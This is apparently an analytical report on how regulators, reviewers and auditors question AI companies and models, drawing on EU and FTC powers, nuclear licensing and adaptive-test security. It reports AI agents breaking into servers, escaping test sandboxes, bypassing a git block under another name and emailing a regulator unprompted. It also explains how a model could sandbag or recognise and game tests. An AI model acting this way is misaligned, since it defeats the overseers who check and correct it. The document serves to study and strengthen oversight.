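In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra were METR staff, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR. Their access was unusually direct, although OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary, which has the same title.

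About five weeks after the investigators published their findings, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

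The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three said former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before.

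The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish an employee for sharing confidential information, even with a trusted reviewer. But whichever account is true, other employees may become more cautious because they can't tell exactly what their colleagues did wrong.

That caution makes a reassuring interview less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance a company has a serious problem, and that an employee who would know about it would mention it 60% of the time if they felt free to speak. If the employee mentions no problem, the chance that there is one falls to about 9%. If fear reduces the 60% to 10%, the same silence lowers the chance only to about 18%. An interview can therefore seem to support a company's account while adding almost nothing to the evidence.

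Written policies may not be enough to remove employees' fear of speaking. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but said Meta undermined it in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. A reviewer should therefore ask employees whether they feel able to speak, as well as asking the company about its rules.

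A review agreement could state which subjects employees may discuss and promise that they will not be punished for honest answers within those limits. The reviewer could choose the interviewees, speak to them without managers present, and keep their names from the company. Staff would also need someone who can tell them before an interview whether a document is too sensitive to share. A reviewer without legal powers can only ask the company to accept these terms, but can state in the published review which ones it refused.

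## Questioning an AI company under legal powers

A regulator with legal powers can require a company to reply by a deadline and can seek penalties for false or incomplete answers. It can also demand documents that staff wrote before they knew anyone would ask, which are harder to tailor to a question than a new explanation. But the company will usually answer through lawyers, who may read each question as narrowly as its wording allows. A loosely worded question that would start a useful conversation in a voluntary review may get an accurate but uninformative reply.

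### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules, mostly through its AI Office. The Act's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* allow the questioning to escalate in stages:

1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a formal request. This stage is optional.
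2. **Information request.** The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act requires the company to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It has to state the purpose of the request, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.
3. **Evaluation.** If that information is insufficient, the AI Office may test the model or have independent experts do so. It may also test one of the most capable models to investigate a large-scale risk, whether or not the company's answers were sufficient.
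4. **Measures.** The Commission may ask the company to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
5. **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Besides breaches of the Act's other rules, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, refusing access to a model, or intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

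Lawyers may supply the answers, but the company remains responsible for them. Because the fines cover misleading and incomplete information, a literally true reply could still be an offence. This limits how narrowly lawyers can safely interpret a question.

The negligence rule also gives companies a reason to check before they reply. When Anthropic gave METR a mistaken first answer about training pressure, the only consequence was a correction. A mistake like that in reply to a formal EU request could lead to a fine if the company was careless. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets the fine, so a company that discovers its mistake has some reason to correct it quickly.

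A fine deters lying only if the regulator has a reasonable chance of discovering the lie. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, so the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, and an honest answer would cost it €300 million by delaying a model. If it cared only about money, it would gain by lying if the chance of the maximum fine was below 20%. The power to test the model is therefore important even if the Commission rarely uses it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access to the model as the most significant part of the evaluation power.

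Under the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is needed to protect the evaluation. Evaluators could then question the model without the company seeing their questions.

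The Commission has less power to question people. Articles 91 and 92 provide for answers from the company's authorised representatives but do not mention interviews with individual employees, so an engineer who knows that an official answer is wrong may never speak to the Commission.

It is unclear whether the Commission had used these powers by December 2026, when they were still very new. The information power dates from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, and the procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Institute's page on them. Articles 91 and 92 don't require the Commission to announce a request, so a lack of publicly known cases would be weak evidence that it had sent none.

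### The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks, using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, as Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

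On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests similar to subpoenas. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026: *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details (Curi 2026: *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

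Testimony can follow up on documents, which give the examiner something specific to ask about. Suppose an internal log shows that staff knew of a security breach a week before the company advertised its strong safeguards. The examiner can ask an executive which people knew about the breach, who approved the advertisement and whether those people had spoken to each other. Each answer can prompt another question within seconds, whereas a new round of written questions might take weeks. The executive also has to answer without a team to draft the reply.

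In this case, however, the FTC had planned to seek testimony before it could have read the companies' documents. Walker cites a report from 30 September that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing demands for both documents and testimony. The 12-day interval was also short for producing and reading the material that a 50-page demand covers. What the FTC learns from the documents may still shape its questions to the executives, but it probably did not decide to question them because of anything in the documents.

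The companies know which documents they have handed over, so their executives can prepare for questions about them. The strategic use of evidence works best when the subject doesn't know what the interviewer has. The FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organisations, which may give it some of that advantage because the companies may not have seen those organisations' records.

The FTC's legal remit also affects what it can usefully ask. Comparing marketing material with internal records is a good way to check whether a company misled its customers about safety. It may be less useful for investigating a risk the company has made no public claim about, such as a model's ability to hide its reasoning.

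Little is publicly known about the results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The October news reports describe the demands but not the answers, so they provide no evidence that the questioning has uncovered anything.

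More information came out that month under the rules on selling shares, which make a company liable for misleading investors. In its share prospectus, Anthropic revealed that four models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An outside partner's cybersecurity test had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, says the company had not previously disclosed these failures. A general duty to disclose can therefore bring out facts that nobody knew to ask about. But it leaves obvious follow-up questions unanswered, such as why nobody stopped the sessions sooner.

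### Follow-up questions in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has asked companies compulsory follow-up questions for decades. When its staff need more information to decide on an application, they send the applicant a request for additional information. If the applicant doesn't reply, the NRC can refuse the licence.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), an evaluation by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the NRC offices sending these requests for information did not specifically track how many they sent. They had no comprehensive count for the previous five years, although the NRC was reviewing more than 2,500 applications a year.

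The companies GAO interviewed were generally satisfied. Some saw the requests as a natural part of dealing with a regulator and praised the NRC's openness to discussion. Two common complaints were that applicants did not always understand what the NRC expected in an application and that NRC staff sometimes departed from their own guidance. The NRC's Inspector General had raised concerns in 2015 about the time and resources the requests took.

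The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade body, was much more critical. It argued in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) that reviews had become more expensive even as reactor designs became safer. The table gives its figures for seven designs, in order of application.

| Reactor design | Length of review (years) | Cost in 2017 dollars |
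|---|---:|---:|
| ABWR | 9.6 | $32.1 million |
| System 80+ | 8.2 | $24.1 million |
| AP600 | 7.5 | $41.0 million |
| AP1000 | 8.4 | $55.4 million |
| ESBWR | 9.1 | $78.4 million |
| U.S. EPR (suspended) | 7.2 | $90.6 million |
| U.S. APWR (unfinished in 2015) | 7.3 | $94.8 million |

Costs rose, but by less than the Institute's summary suggests. The Institute says they more than quadrupled after adjusting for inflation, but the highest figure in its table is 3.9 times the lowest. Among the five completed reviews, the highest is 3.3 times the lowest, and there is no clear trend towards longer reviews. The costs cover all the NRC's work on each design, so they do not show how much of the increase came from follow-up questions.

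The Institute's newest example was a small reactor from the company NuScale. The NRC had forecast that the review would cost $40 million, but after 14 months NuScale expected to pay $55–65 million, in addition to $12 million in fees from before it applied. The Institute thought the review should have been cheaper because the design had only a third as many safety systems as a large reactor. This is reasonable, but an unfamiliar design can also raise more questions. A NuScale employee contributed significantly to the report, so the report is better evidence of the industry's complaints than of whether the questions were necessary.

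From 2015, the NRC tried to send fewer written requests by using more audits, in which its staff examine an applicant's supporting material. The Institute said that some audits were efficient, but that in others the staff asked for large amounts of detail unrelated to any decision. The NRC could therefore send fewer formal requests just because its staff were asking the questions in audits instead.

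Neither evaluation measured how often the questions made a reactor safer. GAO examined the guidance, the number of requests and the strengths and weaknesses of the process. The Institute counted costs, questions and audits, and chose examples that seemed too burdensome, which left out the questions that proved useful. Regulatory scrutiny has changed at least one design. In 2009, NRC staff told Westinghouse, the manufacturer, that it had not shown that part of the AP1000's shield building could withstand the required loads, and Westinghouse revised the design. One case is not enough to establish whether such changes are common enough to justify the cost.

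An AI regulator could avoid this gap in the evidence by recording from the start why staff asked each follow-up question, how long the answer took, and whether the answer changed a decision or the system itself. It could also copy a rule that GAO found in one NRC office. Before staff there sent a further question on the same topic, managers had to discuss whether it was needed.

Speed would matter more here than in nuclear licensing. A reactor may run for decades after an eight-year review, but AI companies often replace a model within months. A slow exchange of questions could end after the company had stopped using the model.

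### Why auditors don't rely on answers alone

Financial auditors also question a company's staff, but under the US standard AS 1105, the answers alone are not enough evidence to support a conclusion about an important claim in the accounts or about whether an internal control works. Auditors must also gather other evidence, for example by inspecting records, watching a procedure, repeating a calculation or getting confirmation from someone outside the company.

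The threat of a penalty may make a company's formal answer more reliable, but without an outside check the answer is still not independent evidence. When a company says that a customer owes it $10 million, for example, its auditor can write to the customer. The equivalent check on an AI company's claim that its monitors catch 95% of bad behaviour is to run the monitors on a sample of known cases.

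The rule could affect when the Commission uses its EU power to test models for compliance. Article 92 allows these tests when the information the Commission has gathered is "insufficient", but does not define the word. An auditor would consider any important answer insufficient if it rested only on the company's word. If the Commission took the same view, it could test a model even when the company had answered every question.

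An AI company's claims are harder to check than ordinary financial accounts, because the company produces most of the relevant evidence. Banks and customers keep their own records of a company's transactions, but usually nobody outside an AI company has a record of how it trained a model. The next best evidence is internal logs from before the inquiry. Records from outside testers, or from organisations whose systems a model has broken into, may be better where they exist.

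### Compulsion and candour

The main benefit of legal powers is reaching companies that would rather not take part. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index did not answer its survey, and METR's pilot allowed companies to leave without a public announcement.

Reaching every company can matter more than getting the fullest answers. Suppose five companies each have a serious problem. If two agree to a voluntary review and each has a 70% chance of revealing its problem, the reviewer learns of 1.4 problems on average. A regulator that compels all five to answer may get more guarded responses, but even if each company has only a 40% chance of revealing its problem, the regulator learns of two on average. Voluntary review would do better if four companies took part, revealing an average of 2.8 problems. The real figures are unknown, but companies with something to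 hide are probably less likely to volunteer, which favours compulsion.

The case against compulsion is that people may stop volunteering information if a regulator can use it against them. Anthropic told METR privately that some of its own experiments had methodological problems. Its lawyers might have advised against telling this to an agency preparing for possible litigation. The FTC's inquiry also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Companies may share less with voluntary reviewers if they expect a regulator to obtain the information later, though there is no public evidence of this yet.

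Even the informal stage of the EU process has legal consequences. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and inviting a company to a structured dialogue restarts that period. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for proceedings that could lead to a fine also accepts that the accused company may gain access to them. The rules protect confidential information, for instance by letting only named outside lawyers and experts see unredacted files, but this may not reassure a worried employee.

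The best evidence that companies can be candid with a regulator that can compel them to answer comes from the nuclear companies that praised the NRC's openness to discussion, though they may have been reluctant to criticise their regulator. They also had long experience of its questions. AI companies have little experience of this kind, and the FTC's relations with them started badly. Ferguson has accused them of trying to frighten the public into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

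Regulators can also use their legal powers selectively. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The FTC's inquiry is not clear evidence of this, because the agency had also subpoenaed OpenAI, but Anthropic's executives were the only ones it publicly confirmed calling to testify. One safeguard is to send several companies an initial set of questions at the same time. The FTC did something similar in September 2025, when it ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information on subjects such as how they limit harm to children.

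Regulators could preserve some candour by letting engineers discuss technical details informally and asking formal questions only when a decision depends on the answer. They could also promise lower penalties to companies that promptly correct their own mistakes. That promise should not cover deliberate lies, and regulators would still need to check the corrected answers.

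## When the subject learns how the questions are chosen

A company that has been through several reviews, or a model trained on the results of earlier tests, may know a good deal about what the next questioner will do. Adapting the questions to earlier answers makes them harder to predict individually, but it also reveals more about how the questioner chooses them.

| What the subject can learn | Effect of adapting, compared with fixed questions |
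|---|---|
| The questions | Harder to learn if the stock is large and evenly used, or if the questioner writes new ones |
| The rule that selects them | Easier, because a fixed list has no such rule |
| The signs that a test is under way | Harder if the questioner adapts to stay realistic, easier if they keep pressing |
| What the questioner suspects | Easier, because each follow-up is a clue |

Exam boards have dealt with the first two problems for more than thirty years.

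### How Kaplan memorised an adaptive exam

In November 1993, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. It was about half as long as the paper version, and ETS could offer it throughout the year because, in theory, no two candidates would get the same exam. The judge in a later lawsuit described what happened next (Motz, 1997, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*).

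In the second half of 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the exam and report the questions they remembered. Their questions overlapped heavily, and Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 then in use. ETS had used a single pool of questions from November 1993 until the start of October 1994, and then switched to a second one, although it had assured a committee of the New York State Senate that it used "many pools of questions simultaneously".

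Kaplan gave ETS the list in December. ETS suspended the exam for the last week of the month, offered it during fewer weeks in 1995 and began rotating its question pools. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. In the 1998 settlement, Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again, as Viadero (1998) reports in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*.

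The episode proved that an organised group could collect the questions, but it left open whether many candidates had done so. Kaplan's president told reporters that students were already passing questions on, but Motz thought this appeared to be untrue. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, reports in *ETS and Test Cheating* that two ETS test developers had warned about coordinated memorising a year before the launch.

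### Why the same questions keep coming up

A program that always picks the most informative item uses the same few repeatedly. Suppose a bank has 500 items, and 50 of them supply 80% of the questions. Someone who memorises those 50 will recognise an average of 16 questions in a 20-question test. If the program drew evenly on the whole bank, someone who memorised any 50 items would recognise two on average.

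Using all items equally often protects less against a group. Each of the 500 items then appears in 4% of tests, so ten people with perfect memories would together see about 168 of them. A candidate who learned all 168 would recognise, on average, nearly seven of the 20 questions on a test. A fixed test that stays in use is weaker still, since one person can memorise all of it. The paper GRE avoided this by using new questions at each sitting.

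Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, measured how uneven item selection can be by simulating candidates taking a test drawn from a bank of 680 mathematics items. The test was used to determine whether each candidate had mastered a certain level. The table compares ordinary selection with two methods of reducing the unevenness, known as exposure control.

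| Selection method | Average questions per test | Correct decisions | Items ever used | Tests containing the most-used item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most informative item | 27.6 | 95.1% | 226 | 68% |
| With a 35% cap | 27.9 | 95.8% | 245 | 35% at most |
| Random at first, then informative | 28.0 | 94.4% | 591 | 56% |
| Both remedies | 28.6 | 94.8% | 604 | 28% |

The cap uses the Sympson–Hetter method. If the program would otherwise select an item in 70% of tests, it asks that item only half the times it selects it and moves on to another the rest of the time. Under the second remedy, the program chooses items mostly at random at the start, when it has little data on the candidate's ability, and relies more on information as the test goes on. Together, the two remedies add about one question per test. Choosing entirely at random took many more questions, 33.7 per test, and only 91.0%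 of decisions were correct.

A cap on overall use can still leave an item badly exposed. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007) point out in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* that an item may be rare overall but go to almost everyone at one level of ability. This would be a particular problem when testing AI models, because the strongest models would all receive the same few hard items. Some methods therefore set a separate cap for each ability level.

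Adding more items to the bank is not enough either. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, found that with the controls then in use, a bank had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly. If each step up in security meant doubling the bank, five steps would take 32 times as many items. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, concluded that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially early in a bank's life. Of the three methods they compared, choosing items by information with a Sympson–Hetter cap was the most vulnerable.

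### Exploiting the selection rule

A candidate can also exploit an adaptive test without having seen any of its questions. One well-known strategy, Wainer's, works when candidates can go back and change their answers. The candidate deliberately answers every question wrong, so that the program keeps offering easier ones, and then goes back and corrects them all. A strong candidate may end up with a perfect score on an easy test. With no wrong answers to show the limit of the candidate's ability, the estimate can be far too high.

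In Kingsbury's strategy, the candidate judges each answer by the difficulty of the next question. If the next question seems easier, the previous answer was probably wrong, so the candidate goes back and changes it.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated 10,000 candidates taking a 30-item test. When candidates answered honestly and could not go back, the typical error was 0.22 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Wainer's strategy, which is to answer wrongly on purpose and then correct the answers, raised the error to 0.87 when changes were unlimited. It also inflated scores by an average of 0.13, but the effect varied widely, and strong candidates tended to gain while weak ones tended to lose. Answering at random and then correcting the answers worked about as well as answering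 wrongly.

Kingsbury's strategy added only 0.05 to the average score. Knowing that an answer was wrong rules out just one option, and real candidates aren't very good at judging which of two questions is harder.

Most adaptive tests have banned going back to earlier items, and candidates dislike the ban. Cui and colleagues found that a good compromise was to divide the test into six blocks of five items and let candidates change answers only within the current block. This cut the typical error under Wainer's strategy to 0.23, almost the same as for an honest test, but did not reduce the small gain from Kingsbury's strategy.

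A language model usually can't go back either, but one that is hiding its abilities doesn't need to. If it fails the early questions, the program will offer it easier ones, and it may never have to fake an answer to a hard one. The questioner can prevent this by asking a few hard questions regardless of the earlier answers. This makes the test somewhat less efficient, because a model that really is weak will fail them all.

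Kingsbury's strategy has a closer parallel in conversation, where a follow-up can reveal to the subject much more than whether the last answer was right. The experiments with mock informants showed that people use the details of a question to work out what the interviewer wants. A questioner can erase that clue with a model by starting again from an earlier point, but not with a company.

### How well models recognise a test

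Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It matters because a model may behave better when tested than in ordinary use, or worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

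These figures show what models can do when someone asks them to look for a test. Counting only what they say unprompted gives a lower figure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5's awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for awareness in the internal activity of six models and found that, in all six, this activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

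Rewording a test does little to hide it if the situation stays the same. Anthropic said it chose not to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the scenarios were many variants of three basic situations, and the model often said that it recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). An investigator agent that improvises the dialogue around a familiar scenario has the same weakness.

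### Making automated audits more realistic

Petri, the program in which one model (the auditor) plays a user to test another, was changed in two ways in January 2026 to make its tests more realistic. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if the message looks implausible. The seed instructions were also revised by hand to add concrete details and make the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results for ten target models. On the Claude models, the revised seeds alone reduced how often the target mentioned being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would mean that a model that had mentioned being tested in 20% of its audits still did so in about 10.5%.

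Anthropic had developed both measures by trying to reduce what models said about being tested. It expected silent awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. As a side effect, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, probably because some of them no longer noticed the opportunity to misbehave. A lower score under the new version could therefore mean that the test had become weaker. In the current version of Petri, Meridian Labs leaves the classifier off by default.

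Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) later used a measure that doesn't depend on what the target says during the audit. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, they asked the target model to compare two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and choose the more realistic one. The realism win rate is how often the model chooses the audit, which would be about half the time if it couldn't tell them apart. For ordinary Petri audits, the rate was 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

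Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the auditor draft four versions of every message. A copy of the target model criticised each draft, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy picked the most realistic result. The win rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. This was a clear improvement, but the models still recognised most of the audits. The procedure also made some audits drift from their purpose, especially with GPT-5.5, whose score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1.

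The same study shows how persistent questioning can reveal that the subject is being tested. The researchers let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, over several branches of the conversation, at roughly the same cost as the rewriting method. The worst behaviour they found was more serious than with rewriting, but the branches looked less realistic. With Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch of each audit had a win rate of only 18%, against 28% for the rewritten audits in that comparison. The branches were also several times longer than ordinary audits, which may partly explain the difference.

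More searching is still the better way to find as many failures as possible in current models, which Ahlqvist and colleagues say rarely appear to game such tests. Realism will matter more if models start gaming them more often. It also affects which failures audits find. In the less realistic audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, but the realistic audits seldom created the conditions for this. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but more often went along with harm that built up gradually during routine work.

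Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions instead of inventing the whole situation. They cut each session at a suitable point and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, a colleague's password or access key was within the target's reach. In another, the file the target needed to edit was locked.

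In a sample of 90 of these audits, the realism win rate was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the real sessions they came from. Audits the auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. Only five of the 900 audits contained a remark suggesting that the target might suspect a test, and none of the remarks was explicit. Such remarks appeared in one in 100 of the real sessions.

This is the most encouraging result so far, although the 90 audits came from only ten sessions. Part of each transcript was also genuine, so the model comparing transcripts could have overlooked an artificial ending. Three exchanges leave little room for adaptive questioning, but a longer continuation would depend more on what the auditor invents and might become less convincing.

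### Training on the failures a test finds

When a developer trains a model on the failures a test found, a better score on that test may mean that the training removed the fault, or only that it taught the model how to behave in situations that look like the test.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement could be real, but readers also need to know how closely the test resembled Astra's training.

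OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addressed this kind of question in an update six days after publication. It clarified which alignment tests the company had built after training, and how one test that offered an opportunity to cheat related to the training and to the incident. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Suppose a search finds that a coding agent cheats on impossible tasks, and the developer trains the agent on those cases. The table gives the results that three explanations predict.

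| Effect of the training | Cheating on the original tests | On new tests that look artificial | On new tests that pass for real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removed the tendency | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| It fixed only the trained cases | Rare | Common | Common |
| It taught the agent to recognise tests | Rare | Rare | Common |

The original tests cannot distinguish between the three explanations. The new tests need to differ in more than wording, and ideally their author should not have seen the training data.

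Training may also stop an agent from admitting that it cheats without stopping the cheating. AuditBench trained models not to confess, and METR worried that training pressure on a model's reasoning could have a similar effect by accident. A judge model that relies on the agent's words would then report little cheating in every column. The questioner has to count the cheating from the agent's commands and files instead.

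As a simple precaution, the developer can hold back some of the failures from training. If a search finds 40 kinds of failure, the developer can train on 20 and test on the other 20. Splitting them at random by prompt would not work, because one version of a failure could end up in the training set and another in the test set. The developer should also rerun the old model on the 20 held-back kinds, because some failures will have been chance events or errors by the judge and would have disappeared without training.

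### Companies and interviewees who know the method

In *Slippery Fish* (2021), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested whether vendors in Chile take advantage of predictable inspections. They randomly varied how inspectors enforced a seasonal ban on selling hake, and sent mystery shoppers to check whether vendors were still offering it. Predictable inspections worked less well than unpredictable ones. Very frequent inspections also worked less well, because they gave vendors more chances to learn how to evade them.

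Like fish vendors, AI companies can take advantage of predictable inspections. If a company knows that reviewers will inspect its monitoring in March, it can assign extra staff that month. If it knows that they always ask about the newest model, it can neglect the older ones.

Knowing the questions in advance does less harm when the subject can prepare a good answer only by doing the right thing. A company that reads a survey about whistleblowing and then adopts a sound policy has improved. METR has published its assurance checklist, and a company that prepares by asking its staff about each assumption will give better answers. It is more useful to keep secret which records will be inspected, which employees will be interviewed and when visits will take place.

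Research on interviews points to a similar distinction. One established way to assess statements is to look for features that are more common in true accounts, such as details of conversations. Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) told some liars about these features, and these liars' statements then scored about as well as truthful ones. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) tested a method based on details that an investigator could check, such as a purchase by bank card. They warned half of their participants that the investigator would look for such details. After the warning, truthful people gave more checkable details but liars did not, which made lies easier to detect.

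Both were laboratory experiments, and a liar with time to prepare could arrange some genuine evidence. Still, the difference makes sense, because a liar can invent a conversation during the interview but cannot create a bank record of a purchase that never happened. For the same reason, a reviewer loses little by announcing that all claims about testing must come with dated logs.

A suspect who knows that interviewers hold back evidence may give a vague account to avoid contradicting it. But the suspect still doesn't know which facts the interviewer has, so holding back evidence may keep some of its value if the interviewer asks for specifics.

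### Countermeasures and their costs

Random choice is usually the easiest protection against a subject that has learned how the questions are chosen. In free conversation, a questioner can write several follow-ups that would each distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and choose one at random. They can also follow up on some answers that seem fine. Suppose a company gives 100 answers and ten of them look doubtful. If the reviewer asks only about those ten, the company can infer that each follow-up reflects a doubt. If the reviewer adds 30 of the other answers at random, only one follow-up in four concerns a doubtful answer. This takes four times as many follow-ups, but it also checks whether the reassuring answers are reliable.

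The tester can also withhold questions until they are needed. Each question works only once if the subject keeps a record, and a company that runs its own model can usually log everything a tester sends. A reserve of 1,000 questions would last for ten tests of 100 if the tester retired each question after use. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or the answer key is right, but the tester could publish each set after retiring it. Dividing the reserve into separate pools limits the damage from a leak, although Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, found that this works better than a single pool only under certain conditions.

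Rotating the questioners makes it harder for a subject to learn one person's or program's habits. But scores also depend on who asks, as tests of Bloom showed. If the questioner changes between two versions of a model, nobody can tell which change moved the score. Having the old and new questioners both test the same version solves this, but it requires an extra round of testing. When the subject is a company, a new reviewer also has to learn what the last one knew.

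Keeping a test out of training preserves its value as a measure, but it means the developer doesn't train on some failures it knows about. This is hard to justify when a fault is dangerous, so the developer should then fix the fault, stop using that test as evidence and have somebody build a new one. Open-source tests need particular care because anyone can read them. Petri's seeds, for example, may end up in a model's training data without the developer intending it.

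Independent records are the hardest to defeat by learning the method, because they don't depend on the subject's answers. Lim and Neo note that Anthropic and OpenAI found cases of agents exceeding their instructions by monitoring real work inside their companies. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on the program git by calling it under another name. Outside researchers rarely see such records, which contain private conversations and company secrets, and for many open-weight models nobody collects them. A company could let a reviewer choose random dates and examine redacted logs from those days. The logs would have to exist before the reviewer chose the dates, and the company should not be able to alter them afterwards.
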